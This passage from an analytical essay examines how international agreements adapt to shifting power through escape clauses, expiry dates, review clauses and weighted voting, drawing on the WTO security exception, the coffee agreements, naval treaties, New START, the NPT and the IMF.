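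For decades governments rarely used the national security exception in world trade rules. Then Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia, and in 2019 a WTO panel ruled on the exception for the first time. The panel rejected Russia's argument that each member alone decides what national security means, but it found that Russia had acted within the exception, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. The United States had also argued that the exception was "self-judging". An American diplomat called the ruling "unpersuasive", according to the Washington Examiner's *US objects to WTO ruling limiting national security justification for tariffs*.

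The United States justified duties on imported metals as a matter of national security. China, Turkey, Norway and Switzerland challenged the duties, as the Wilson Center's *Recent WTO Ruling Against the United States Highlights Challenges in Dispute Resolution* recounts, and WTO panels ruled against the United States in 2022. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* (Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, 2024) points out that panels concentrate on when a state may act and pay less attention to what it does. A state with a real emergency might therefore get away with measures that go far beyond what the emergency requires.

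Governments have reason to prefer Article XXI to a safeguard, because the safeguards agreement lets exporters seek compensation and eventually retaliate. World Trade Scanner's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO* describes a debate in which the United States said that its tariffs fell under Article XXI, and India answered that they resembled safeguards. Exporters can use the agreement's remedies against those tariffs only if India is right.

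In December 2025 the United States restated its view that each country has a sovereign right to protect its essential security. In March 2026, according to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), it asked for an official interpretation under which a WTO panel would only note that a member had invoked the exception, without reviewing the claim. Naidu (2026), in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, warns that this could shield rich countries' industrial policies in a way that most developing countries could not copy. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a meeting in the fall of 2026 produced no decision on proposed reforms. Panel review already has little force, because a state that loses can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members.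 The United States has blocked appointments to that body for six years, and had done so 100 times by the count in Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

Rosendorff and Milner's model suggests that letting members retaliate immediately against a security measure that harms them could partly replace judicial review. A government would then have reason to invoke the exception only when the measure was worth the retaliation, and nobody would need to examine its motives.

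Pressure from domestic producers may explain the metal tariffs at least as well as the rise of China does. The tariffs led to disputes with Canada, Mexico and the European Union as well as China, so they are not a clear case of a declining founder using Article XXI to escape its own trade rules.

### Why a lasting power shift defeats the clause

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, each year's pressure is independent of the last, so one bad year does not make another more likely. A power shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the founder in the earlier example permanently loses its lead in steel and now gains 60 from protection every year. Because the penalty for using the clause is only 25, it does so every year. Its partner loses 25 each time, and its own occasional escapes reduce that loss only to an average of 21.5 a year. Without any agreement the partner would lose only 10, so it leaves,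 even though the same clause had kept the agreement together through temporary shocks.

New terms could still save the agreement. If the founder won permanent permission to protect its steel and paid its partner 20 a year in return, the founder would get 37.5 a year instead of the 35 it could get with no agreement, and the partner would lose 1.5 instead of 10. But the members would have to negotiate those terms, because an escape clause cannot produce them.

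Time-limited escape clauses do not resolve a lasting loss of competitiveness. Under the WTO safeguards agreement, a rich founder must resume its obligation after eight years at most and then wait another eight before protecting the same product again. An industry that has recovered can cope with the renewed competition. If the industry has lost its lead for good, the founder must accept the loss, seek new terms or turn to a looser exception such as GATT Article XXI.

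An escape clause is also of limited use to a rising state, which usually wants more votes or a larger share of the gains. Suspending an obligation provides neither, though threatening to do so may help the state bargain.

Still, a suspension lets members wait without breaking the agreement, which is useful because they often cannot tell at first whether a change will last. A government that keeps asking for extensions is probably facing more than a temporary shock. Drafters could therefore require members to open talks on new terms at the second extension. Rosendorff and Milner think that renegotiating a whole agreement is much more burdensome than using an escape clause and less likely to succeed, which is a good reason to save renegotiation for lasting changes.

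Suspending an obligation should also become more burdensome over time. The three-year bar on retaliation has roughly this effect, since a government can begin protection easily but has more reason to settle as the bar nears its end. If suspension stayed easy, a founder could keep suspending its obligation and put off the talks.

Temporary suspension is riskier in arms control. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces and most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons contain no right to it, although some allow withdrawal or have a fixed term. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that one reason is that leaders face fewer unexpected domestic demands over arms control, partly because the military often helps to shape the agreements. Another likely reason is that a state could use a suspension to build weapons it would not give up afterwards. A limit on AI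 development might be just as hard to restore after a suspension.

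## Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An expiry date and a review clause both name a year in which members must meet and reconsider their agreement. If the members fail to agree, an agreement with an expiry date ends, while one with a review clause continues on its old terms.

A treaty with no clause on ending or leaving normally has no end date, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that the treaty's members have no right to withdraw. A fixed term is therefore a deliberate departure from the legal default, as Koremenos notes in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book.

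### How the default outcome affects bargaining

In the earlier two-state example, the treaty gives the founder 70 a year and its partner 30. At first, they could get 55 and 15 alone. Suppose that by the year named in the treaty, the amount the founder could get alone has fallen to 45 and the partner's has risen to 25.

At a review, the partner cannot credibly threaten to leave, because it gets 30 under the old terms and would get only 25 outside the treaty. The founder can therefore refuse any change. If the treaty is about to expire, however, the founder cannot fall back on the old terms and will get 45 without a new treaty. If the two states split the surplus equally, as they did the first time, the founder gets 60 and the partner 40. The expiry date therefore transfers 10 a year from the founder to the partner.

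The table extends this to other shifts. It assumes that at a review the founder gives up only what it must to keep the partner from leaving, and that after an expiry the two states split the surplus equally.

| Size of the shift | Outside options (founder, partner) | Shares after a review (founder, partner) | Shares after an expiry (founder, partner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55, 15 | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
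| 10 | 45, 25 | 70, 30 | 60, 40 |
| 20 | 35, 35 | 65, 35 | 50, 50 |
| 30 | 25, 45 | 55, 45 | 40, 60 |

A founder that expects to decline should prefer a review, and a state that expects to rise should prefer an expiry date. Meyer (2010) similarly argues that a state that expects to become more powerful gives up future bargaining strength when it joins an agreement that is hard to leave. Before joining, it will often demand either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a sunset clause or a right to withdraw.

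An expiry date also creates a risk that the talks will fail and everyone will lose. After a shift of 10, the partner gets 40 if the talks succeed and 25 if they fail, compared with a certain 30 under a review. It should prefer the expiry date only if it thinks the chance of failure is below two in three. The founder does worse with an expiry date whether or not the talks succeed, and its main reason to accept one is that the partner might not join without it.

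If renewal requires every member's consent, even a small member can threaten to end the agreement. A single dissatisfied member has much less power when a majority can renew the agreement for everyone.

### Why states limit the length of their agreements

Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) explains why states limit how long an agreement lasts as a way to learn how it works. In its model, two states know how much they will gain together but not how the gain will be divided. For example, they might pay equally for a research venture worth $25 billion and expect to gain $12.5 billion each, but the resulting technology may suit one country's industry better.

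Two states planning a joint venture can sign an agreement that lasts two periods, or one that lasts a single period and is then renegotiated. Suppose the venture yields $25 billion in each period, and one state gets $17.5 billion while the other gets $7.5 billion. Without renegotiation, their totals after two periods are $35 billion and $15 billion. If they restore an equal split after the first period, perhaps by making the luckier state pay more of the costs, the totals are $30 billion and $20 billion. A state that does not know which side it will be on expects $25 billion in both cases, but renegotiation narrows the range of outcomes. A risk-averse state will therefore prefer the shorter agreement, as long as renegotiating is not too expensive.

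Renegotiation is less useful if the states cannot tell what effect the agreement has had. If a country's economy grows more than expected, the cause may be the agreement or a good harvest. Koremenos uses "noise" to mean variation that the agreement did not cause. The model predicts shorter terms when states are more uncertain about how the agreement will divide the gains, and longer terms when there is more noise. In a version with more periods, noise also lengthens the first term, because the states need more time to learn the agreement's effects.

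This model assumes that the states' relative bargaining power does not change, so renegotiation restores the original split of gains. Koremenos acknowledges that a state that gains more than expected may also become stronger and refuse to give back the difference. Renegotiation then offers less insurance, and cautious states will more often choose an agreement without renegotiation.

*Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos 2002) deals with power directly. States often expect their relative bargaining power to change but cannot predict how. Koremenos argues that they can still cooperate if they choose the agreement's length and renegotiation terms with this in mind. A third model, in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), treats a limited term as insurance against events that nobody controls. It predicts that states will use limited terms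 more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when such terms are more expensive.

### The evidence from many agreements

Koremenos tested the 2005 predictions on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found strong support for them. The sample later grew into the Continent of International Law dataset, which *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes. The dataset contains 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 that Koremenos drew at random from the United Nations Treaty Series. One group of coders recorded each agreement's provisions, and another judged what problems its members faced. This separation matters because a coder who had just read an expiry clause might be quicker to conclude that the members were uncertain. The coders found a high level of uncertainty behind 60 percent of the agreements.

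Over 80 percent of the economic agreements in the sample have limited terms, as do just over half of the environmental ones. The average agreement has no escape clause. This seems to conflict with Rosendorff and Milner's view that renegotiation is more burdensome than an escape clause, but they were writing about trade. Koremenos explained in an earlier paper on the dataset that the economic agreements in the sample cover money, investment, finance and agricultural commodities.

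Cooperation can be extensive even when agreements have limited terms. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on American farm exports. Cotton was important in all four, but tobacco and tallow disappeared from some of the later ones, and the total value rose and fell. Counting each expiry as a failure would miss this continued cooperation. Koremenos also argues that members of a short agreement may promise more. The coffee agreements, for example, arguably required larger changes in behavior than the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date.

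Copelovitch and Putnam reanalyzed the 2005 data in *Design in Context* (2014) and found that uncertainty only partly explains time limits. States that already had agreements with each other were more likely to limit the duration of a new one, and less likely to include an exit clause or let a third party settle disputes. Existing agreements also changed the effect of uncertainty. States with a record of successful cooperation may be more willing to set time limits because they are less afraid that an expiry will end that cooperation. If so, a time limit is riskier for rivals making their first agreement, even though they may be the most uncertain about its effects.

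Limited terms also seem to speed up the first negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without a limited term took twice as long to negotiate. This fits Fearon's theory that states bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. But the time limit may not have caused the difference, since states may choose permanent agreements for subjects that are harder to negotiate anyway. The saving may also be temporary, because a single renewal that took as long as the first negotiation would use it up.

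States also renegotiate without a deadline. *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?* argues that governments reopen investor-protection treaties after learning about their legal and political consequences, especially when a foreign investor brings a case against them. This is a reason to let certain events trigger a review, since important information may arrive long before the scheduled year.

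### Coffee agreements that followed a shift in production

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 limited how much coffee each exporting country could sell, to raise and stabilize the price. Importing countries, including the United States, helped enforce the limits. An exporter's share of the total quota determined its income from the agreement and its voting weight.

Brazil and Colombia were the leading exporters and wanted fixed shares that would preserve their position. Many African countries were increasing their production quickly and wanted shares that could change. Koremenos argues that the fight over quotas could not have been settled in a permanent agreement. Under a five-year agreement, African governments could accept small quotas for the time being while the Latin American producers kept large ones.

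The members redistributed quotas in the agreements of 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in 1983. Because votes followed quotas, Brazil, a founder, gave up both income and influence in stages, and the agreement survived each change.

Two features of the coffee market probably made this easier. Governments could measure exports, which gave them some common basis for arguing about who had gained. And because the market was growing, a country could lose share without selling less. But the agreements did not work continuously, and they operated without quotas for most of the 1970s.

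The expiry date also protected the United States. The US government disliked interfering with markets but feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin Latin American economies and help its Cold War enemies. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably not have joined a permanent agreement.

The quota system ended in July 1989, when members suspended it after failing to agree on a successor to the 1983 agreement. They disagreed over how to divide the quotas among types of coffee and what to do about exporters that sold more cheaply to countries outside the agreement. Brazil resisted a further cut in its share.

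Koremenos sees the end of the system as a success because the members no longer needed a cartel: coffee prices had risen and stabilized, Latin American economies had diversified and the United States had won the Cold War. Her argument is more convincing for the United States than for the exporters. Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimates that the agreement raised coffee prices 75 percent above the level expected under ordinary competition among exporters, and transferred about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries. The end of the quotas explains about four-fifths of the later fall in prices, which brought back the exporters' original problem.

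Pichop and Kemegue (2005) conclude in *International Coffee Agreement* that the agreement adapted to changes in its environment but failed because its membership was incomplete and its members had conflicting aims. This fits the dispute over cheap sales to non-members, which reduced members' gains from limiting exports. It is also compatible with the weakening of the United States' political reasons for paying high prices, which left members with a smaller surplus to divide. Redistributing quotas could not replace what was lost.

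The coffee agreements are good evidence that fixed terms can help a regime survive a gradual change in its members' relative strength. But they are only one case, and Koremenos uses them to illustrate a theory rather than test it.

### Naval limits and the expiry of 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships and other capital ships, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It was to run until the end of 1936 and then continue unless a member gave two years' notice. Notice from one member would end the treaty for all. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended limits to smaller ships and had a firm end date, also at the end of 1936, with a conference planned for 1935.

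The first renegotiation gave Japan somewhat better terms. In the 1930 London treaty, it accepted about 60 percent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers but received about 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers still regarded the ratios as humiliating. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, and it demanded a common upper limit for all the major navies. When the other powers refused, Japan left the London talks in January 1936, and both treaties ended that December. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaties had allowed.

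The end date gave Japan a lawful way out, but it probably did not cause Japan to leave. Japan had already occupied Manchuria and announced its withdrawal from the League of Nations, and a government willing to do this might have broken a permanent treaty too. Even a ratio that followed industrial strength would not have satisfied Japan, because it demanded equality with the United States, whose industry was still several times larger.

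Naval ratios are also harder to adjust than coffee quotas. An exporter that gives up part of its share may still sell more coffee if the market grows, but a country that lets a rival's navy catch up loses some security even if both fleets grow. An expiry date forces members to renegotiate, though whether an acceptable bargain exists depends on what they are dividing.

The two treaties held for most of their term. They stopped a battleship-building race that none of the members could easily afford, and Japan's two years' notice gave the other members time to plan for the treaties' end.

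### New START and the limits of a single extension

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It took effect in February 2011 for a ten-year term, which the two governments could extend by up to five years. The first Trump administration delayed an extension while it sought limits that would also cover China. The Biden administration then agreed with Russia on the full five years, and the extension began on February 3, 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired.

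New START allowed no second extension. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although the treaty gave it no right to do so, and said it would still respect the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to those limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor in force.

The most important power shift here involved a country outside the treaty. China's nuclear arsenal was growing, and American officials were increasingly reluctant to accept limits that applied only to the United States and Russia. An expiry date can force existing members to negotiate, but it cannot bring in an outsider. The war in Ukraine had also damaged relations and kept on-site inspections from resuming after the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them in 2020. The treaty's expiry therefore cannot clearly be attributed to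 China's rise alone.

To avoid such a gap, founders could let members extend the old limits several times for short periods. This weakens the pressure to negotiate, but it lets members keep a useful limit while they work on a larger bargain.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty moved from a deadline to reviews

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The five states it recognizes as nuclear powers may keep theirs but must pursue disarmament. During the negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Germany and Italy, among others, objected that they could not make a permanent promise when nobody knew how nuclear technology or their own security would develop.

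Koremenos explains in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* that the nuclear powers could lose little from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while states that gave up nuclear weapons could lose a great deal. Their rivals might acquire the weapons, their alliances might weaken, or the rules might hold back their civilian nuclear industries.

The superpowers argued that an end date would encourage states to acquire weapons before it arrived. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for each state that did not give notice. The final compromise set a first term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text did not list ending the treaty as an option. This arrangement was safer than an ordinary expiry date because a single dissatisfied state could not end the treaty for the others.

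Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met every five years to review how it was working. The 1980 conference ended without a final document because members disagreed over disarmament and access to civilian nuclear technology. By the mid-1980s, they could see that trade in this technology was continuing under international inspection. The treaty's initial 25-year term gave them time to distinguish its effects from other influences on their security and economies.

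In 1995 the 163 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. According to Koremenos, interviews suggest that essentially all of them arrived in favor of an extension and disagreed mainly over whether to make it indefinite or renew it in 25-year periods. The non-nuclear states used the occasion to obtain commitments on disarmament, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

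States without nuclear weapons have had less bargaining power since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, because it no longer depends on their renewed consent. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all failed to agree on a final document, and each time the treaty stayed in force unchanged. In 2015 the main obstacle was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia blocked the text over its references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

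As in the two-state example, the members gained protection against a collapse that would have harmed nearly all of them, but the non-nuclear states lost their best occasion to demand better terms. The trade-off may have been worth it, since many of those states relied on the treaty to keep their neighbors from building weapons.

### Reviews that can change the rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires expert panels to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. Based on these reviews, members can speed up the reductions for any chemical already on the list. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. The change binds every member without a new round of ratification, so no government can keep the old schedule by refusing to approve the new one.

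The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990 members decided to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Adding a chemical to the list is harder than changing a deadline because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The voting rule has also changed. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which favored the rich countries. A 1990 amendment instead required separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries. The members made this change while trying to bring in China and India, whose growing use of the chemicals could have undone the others' reductions.

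The protocol shows that reviews can produce real change without an expiry date if decisions don't require unanimity. But its adjustments mostly respond to new science and cheaper substitutes, which often make stricter limits better for everyone. A power shift creates a conflict over who gets more, and a founder is unlikely to accept a majority decision on that as readily.

The agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 2020 combines a review with a distant expiry date. It lasts 16 years, until July 2036. The United States, Mexico and Canada set their first joint review for July 1, 2026. If all three confirm at that review that they want to extend the agreement, a new 16-year term begins. If any declines, the agreement stays in force and they must review it every year until they agree on an extension or the term runs out.

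In 2017 the United States, the strongest member of NAFTA, proposed that the agreement expire every five years unless all three countries renewed it. Canada and Mexico objected that companies would not invest under such a short guarantee. The United States was not the rising state, but it was the member that could best manage without an agreement. Canada and Mexico depended heavily on the American market, so a threat to end the agreement would have put more pressure on them than on the United States.

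The 16-year compromise weakens this threat but does not remove it. A government that refuses to confirm loses nothing immediately, because the old terms continue for ten more years. But investors in a factory that will operate for 20 years have reason to worry once the first confirmation fails. The pressure begins then and grows as 2036 approaches, and it is probably greatest on the country that most needs the investment.

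### Whether a known end date rewards waiting

A common objection to expiry dates is that they encourage members to delay renewal. A rising state has reason to wait if it will be stronger next year. Members may also cheat as the expiry date approaches, or prepare for the period after it, as the superpowers warned during the NPT negotiations.

How much a state gains by waiting depends on how long the next agreement will last. Suppose the treaty in the two-state example expires when each state could get 35 alone, and an equal split of the surplus would give each 50. A year later, the partner could get 45 alone and the founder 25, so an equal split would give the partner 60. If the partner waits that year without a treaty, it gets 35 for the year and then 60 a year, instead of 50 a year from the start.

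| Length of the renewal | Partner's total if it signs now | Partner's total if it waits one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 35 |
| 2 years | 100 | 95 |
| 3 years | 150 | 155 |
| 10 years | 500 | 575 |

The totals cover only the renewal period, because the partner can demand 60 afterwards whether it signs or waits. It should sign a renewal of one or two years but wait if the renewal would last three years or more. So when power is shifting quickly, a short renewal removes the reason to wait, as would a long renewal whose terms adjust along the way.

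A permanent agreement has the same problem, since a rising state may wait before joining and the founder can stall afterwards. An expiry date at least means both lose something by delaying.

When an agreement has an expiry date, members may be tempted to cheat near the end, because in the last year they may have no future cooperation to lose. If a member values next year's cooperation at 80 percent of this year's but sees only an even chance of renewal, it will act as if next year's were worth 40 percent. Members can reduce this danger by deciding on renewal well before the final year, while they still have something to lose. The danger is most serious in weapons agreements, because a state that gets ahead in the last months may keep its advantage permanently.

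Expiry also concentrates change in a single year, and Powell's work suggests that a declining state is more likely to act early if it faces a large, sudden loss than a series of small ones. A founder that expects to lose half its share on a known date has a reason to break the agreement beforehand. The coffee producers largely avoided this problem because Brazil's share fell by only 8.4 percentage points over two decades.

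Frequent renewals take time and political effort, especially when an agreement has many members. Founders can instead start with a short trial agreement, as the satellite organization Intelsat did with its interim arrangement of 1964, and choose a longer term once they know more. If members are mainly unsure how the rules will work, one renegotiation may be enough. If their relative power is likely to keep changing, they will need either repeated renewals or terms that adjust without a new negotiation.

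## Votes and seats that follow capability or contribution

Under weighted voting, some members of an organization have more votes than others, usually because they are larger or contribute more. If the weights change as members rise and decline, an agreement can adapt to a power shift without ending or requiring a new treaty. Some organizations use seats for the same purpose, giving every member of a governing board one vote but reserving places on the board for the strongest states.

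An automatic rule uses a formula to update votes from new data, without needing anyone's consent. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population, and each state's weight changes when the EU updates its population figures every year. The satellite organization Intelsat similarly adjusted each member's votes to its use of the satellites. Elsewhere, members renegotiate the votes periodically and keep the old ones if they fail to agree. This favors a declining founder, as an ordinary review clause does. Some treaties have no procedure for updating votes, so members would have to amend the treaty to change them.

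### What a formula has to specify

Negotiators must first agree on what to measure. Each IMF member has a quota, the amount it must contribute, which also determines most of its votes. A 2008 formula guides the size of these quotas. As the IMF explains, the formula gives 50 percent of the weight to a country's GDP, 30 percent to its openness to trade and finance, 15 percent to how much its economy fluctuates and 5 percent to its international reserves.

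*A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) shows that each of these choices helps some members and hurts others. The formula measures GDP mostly at market exchange rates. Poorer countries would count for more if it relied on purchasing power parity, which adjusts for their lower prices. By that measure, emerging and developing economies produce about 60 percent of world output, but they have only 40 percent of the votes. The openness variable favors rich countries because it counts some cross-border flows twice.

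The figures used to allocate votes are always somewhat old. The IMF (2025) updated its quota data in September 2025, with a series that ended in 2023. Its quota formula also averages GDP over three years, which keeps a temporary shock from changing the votes but delays the response to a real power shift. If a member's capability doubles every year, a three-year average that ended two years ago is only about a seventh of its present capability. Averaging and long intervals between updates therefore benefit declining states, so rising states want recent data and frequent updates.

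Members must also decide whether the formula applies to all votes or only to new ones. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that if the IMF applied its formula to every quota, the American share of the votes would fall from about 16.5 to 13.99 percent and China's would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent. The United States would then lose its veto, because a change in quotas needs 85 percent of all votes and a member needs more than 15 percent to block it alone. But the IMF typically uses the formula only to divide new quotas. If members increased total quotas by half and divided the whole increase by the formula, the United States would still have about 15.7 percent of the votes and China about 8.7 percent. If the formula kept giving the same results, a second such increase would leave the United States with 15.1 percent, and a third would end its veto.

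Most formulas also have floors that protect small members. Each IMF member originally had 250 votes regardless of its size, but these mattered less as quotas grew. An amendment, whose text the Parliament of Australia has published, replaced the fixed number with 5.502 percent of all votes, divided equally among the members, so the floor now rises with the total. Rising states and weak states may want different reforms. Applying the formula strictly would help China but reduce the shares of many of the poorest members.

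A cap can limit either a member's total share or how fast the share changes. The IMF's Diriyah Guiding Principles (2026) call for "avoiding excessive change" in any member's quota share in a single review. Limiting the pace suits a declining founder, and it may also help the rising state if Powell is right that a large, sudden loss gives the declining side more reason to act early.

### Why a share of the votes is not a share of power

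Suppose a founder has 60 percent of the votes, its two partners have 25 and 15 percent, and decisions need more than half. The founder can decide every vote alone. If the shares change to 45, 35 and 20 percent, no member can win alone, but any two can win together. All three then have equal power, although the founder has more than twice as many votes as the smallest member.

The Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting how often each member is decisive. A member is decisive in a group that can win a vote if the group would lose without it. With weights of 45, 35 and 20, the winning groups are the three possible pairs and the full group of three. Both members of each pair are decisive, but nobody is decisive in the full group, because any two members can win without the third. Each member is therefore decisive in two of the six cases and has a third of the power. With weights of 60,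 25 and 15, the founder, with 60, is the only member that is ever decisive, so it has all the power.

The Shapley-Shubik index uses orders instead of groups. For every possible order of the members, it adds their votes one at a time and credits the member whose votes first reach the threshold. Three members can be ordered in six ways. With votes of 45, 35 and 20, the second member in the order always completes the majority. Each member is second in two of the six orders, so each again scores a third.

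Between these two cases, the founder suddenly goes from having all of the power to having a third of it, because it loses its majority. The table shows the Banzhaf index, in percent, for a simple majority and for a rule that requires at least 70 percent of the votes.

| Weights (founder, second, third) | Power under a simple majority | Power if decisions need 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 25, 15 | 100, 0, 0 | 60, 20, 20 |
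| 51, 30, 19 | 100, 0, 0 | 60, 20, 20 |
| 49, 31, 20 | 33, 33, 33 | 50, 50, 0 |
| 45, 35, 20 | 33, 33, 33 | 50, 50, 0 |

Under the higher threshold, the founder cannot decide alone, but it loses less power when its share of the votes falls. It also keeps a veto as long as it has more than 30 percent of the votes. When the founder's weight falls from 51 to 49, the third member loses all its power even though its own weight rises from 19 to 20, because the two no longer reach 70 percent together.

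Sudden jumps of this size are mainly a problem for small groups. Suppose decisions need a simple majority and the founder has many partners, each with 5 percent of the votes. By the Shapley-Shubik index, the founder has 91 percent of the power when it has 50 percent of the votes, 75 percent when it has 45 percent, and 50 percent when it has 35 percent. Its power falls steadily and stays well above its share of the votes, as long as the small members do not vote together. If the founder had 45 percent and all the other members formed a bloc, the bloc would win every vote. A founder should therefore care about who gains the votes it loses, as well as how many.

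The Banzhaf index treats every combination of members as equally likely, and the Shapley-Shubik index does the same for every order in which members could join a coalition, although real states have regular allies and rivals. Both indices also measure only the influence members have through voting. A member with very few votes may still get what it wants if its departure would ruin the agreement.

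### Four organizations and their legal texts

| Organization | What earns extra votes or a reserved seat | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | A larger quota, with an economic formula as a guide | Members with 85 percent of all votes | At least every five years |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Being among the members most advanced in nuclear technology | The outgoing board | Every year |
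| International Labour Organization | Being a state of "chief industrial importance" | The governing body, subject to appeal | When the need arises |
| UN Security Council | Being one of the five states that the Charter names | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five | No schedule |

At the IMF, the formula only guides a negotiation. Changing quotas requires 85 percent of the votes, according to the text of the IMF's articles published by the Department of Justice Canada. The original text, available from GovInfo, required four-fifths, so a state needed more than 20 percent of the votes to block a change, which is more than the United States holds today. Members have completed sixteen quota reviews and raised quotas in nine of them. In the fifteenth, the United States blocked a redistribution that most members supported, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF voting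 rights redistribution* (2019). The sixteenth ended in 2023 with a 50 percent increase that left every member's share the same. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that this increase was still waiting for the US Congress in October 2026. The US Treasury secretary has said that any later realignment should reflect a new formula.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it to detect military use. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the negotiations over who sits on its Board of Governors. An American draft of 1955 reserved seats for the states that contributed the most technical assistance and nuclear material, and for the main producers. Burma warned of a "monopoly", and Egypt argued that states claiming superiority should have to prove it. Belgium, a major producer, answered that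 without the producers there would be no agency. The final statute of 1956 gave most of the reserved seats to the five members most advanced in nuclear technology and to the most advanced member in each of eight regions that those five did not represent. It kept three seats for contributors, two of them for producers from a list of four countries.

The outgoing Board chooses the most advanced members every year, so it could respond quickly to a power shift. In practice, it has mostly chosen the same states. Nine of the ten that held these seats in 1957 held them again in 1963. Argentina replaced the tenth, Brazil, but both countries were on the Board in both years because the one without such a seat held an elected one.

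Members of the IAEA have made room for new nuclear states by adding seats to its Board. The Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, printed a version of the statute that provided for nine members from those most advanced in nuclear technology, up from five. An amendment adopted in 1984 made room for China. The best-known removal had little to do with technology. In 1977 the Board replaced South Africa with Egypt because of apartheid. The statute does not define "most advanced", and an IAEA report shows that members were still discussing criteria in 1995. Because the test is vague and the board that applies it each year includes the incumbents, the system has kept membership stable more than it has adjusted to changes in capability.

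The International Labour Organization sets labor standards, and governments share its governing body with employers and workers. Ten of the 28 government seats belong to the states of chief industrial importance. The governing body decides which states qualify, but an impartial committee must consider the question first, and a state that disagrees can appeal to the full conference. India objected when the first list left it out, and the Council of the League of Nations, which then made the final decision, included it in 1922. Six of the eight states on the 1922 list are among today's ten. Belgium and Canada have dropped off, while the United States, Russia, China and Brazil have joined. The list has changed slowly, but more than the permanent membership of the Security Council. Members voted in 1986 to abolish the reserved seats. That amendment needs ratification by at least five of the ten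 states that hold them, and it was still not in force nearly forty years later.

The UN Charter names the permanent members of the Security Council and sets no test of capability for them. Two of the seats have changed hands. In 1971 the General Assembly recognized the government in Beijing as China's representative in place of the one in Taiwan, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat. Neither change brought in a new rising state. In 1965 UN members enlarged the Council from 11 to 15, but the four new seats were elected and had no veto. A substantive decision now needs nine votes and no veto. The five permanent members have about 98 percent of the voting power by the Shapley-Shubik index and about 83 percent by the Banzhaf index. These figures differ enough that neither index should be treated as exact.

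### Why votes follow economic power only in part

Kaya (2015) points out in *Power and Global Economic Institutions* that organizations with the same leading members distribute votes differently, so votes do not simply reflect power. In the 1940s, the United States and its allies designed the IMF and the World Bank with weighted votes but gave every state an equal vote in the trade organization they planned at the same time. Between 2008 and 2010, Brazil, China and India turned more of their economic growth into votes at the IMF than at the World Bank.

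Kaya argues that institutions "adjust" power in several ways. One is that the dominant states' view of an organization's purpose affects whom they want to have a say. For instance, governments that think the World Bank should serve only the poorest countries may disagree about how to distribute its votes with governments that want it to lend to middle-income countries too.

An organization that needs a rising state's contribution has more reason to offer it votes, much as Koremenos and colleagues conjecture. The IMF relies heavily on its members' own money, while the World Bank's main lending arm raises money by selling bonds. This comparison fits the explanation, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of funding from those of purpose and procedure.

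Existing procedures can slow a redistribution of votes even when nobody has a veto. When some World Bank members are due to receive more shares, the others have a right to buy enough to keep their rank. When China asked in the 1980s for a larger stake to match its "position among nations", 21 members responded by using this right. Governments care about rank partly for prestige. Britain and France, which had both resisted falling behind Japan, have asked for equal votes at the IMF since 1990.

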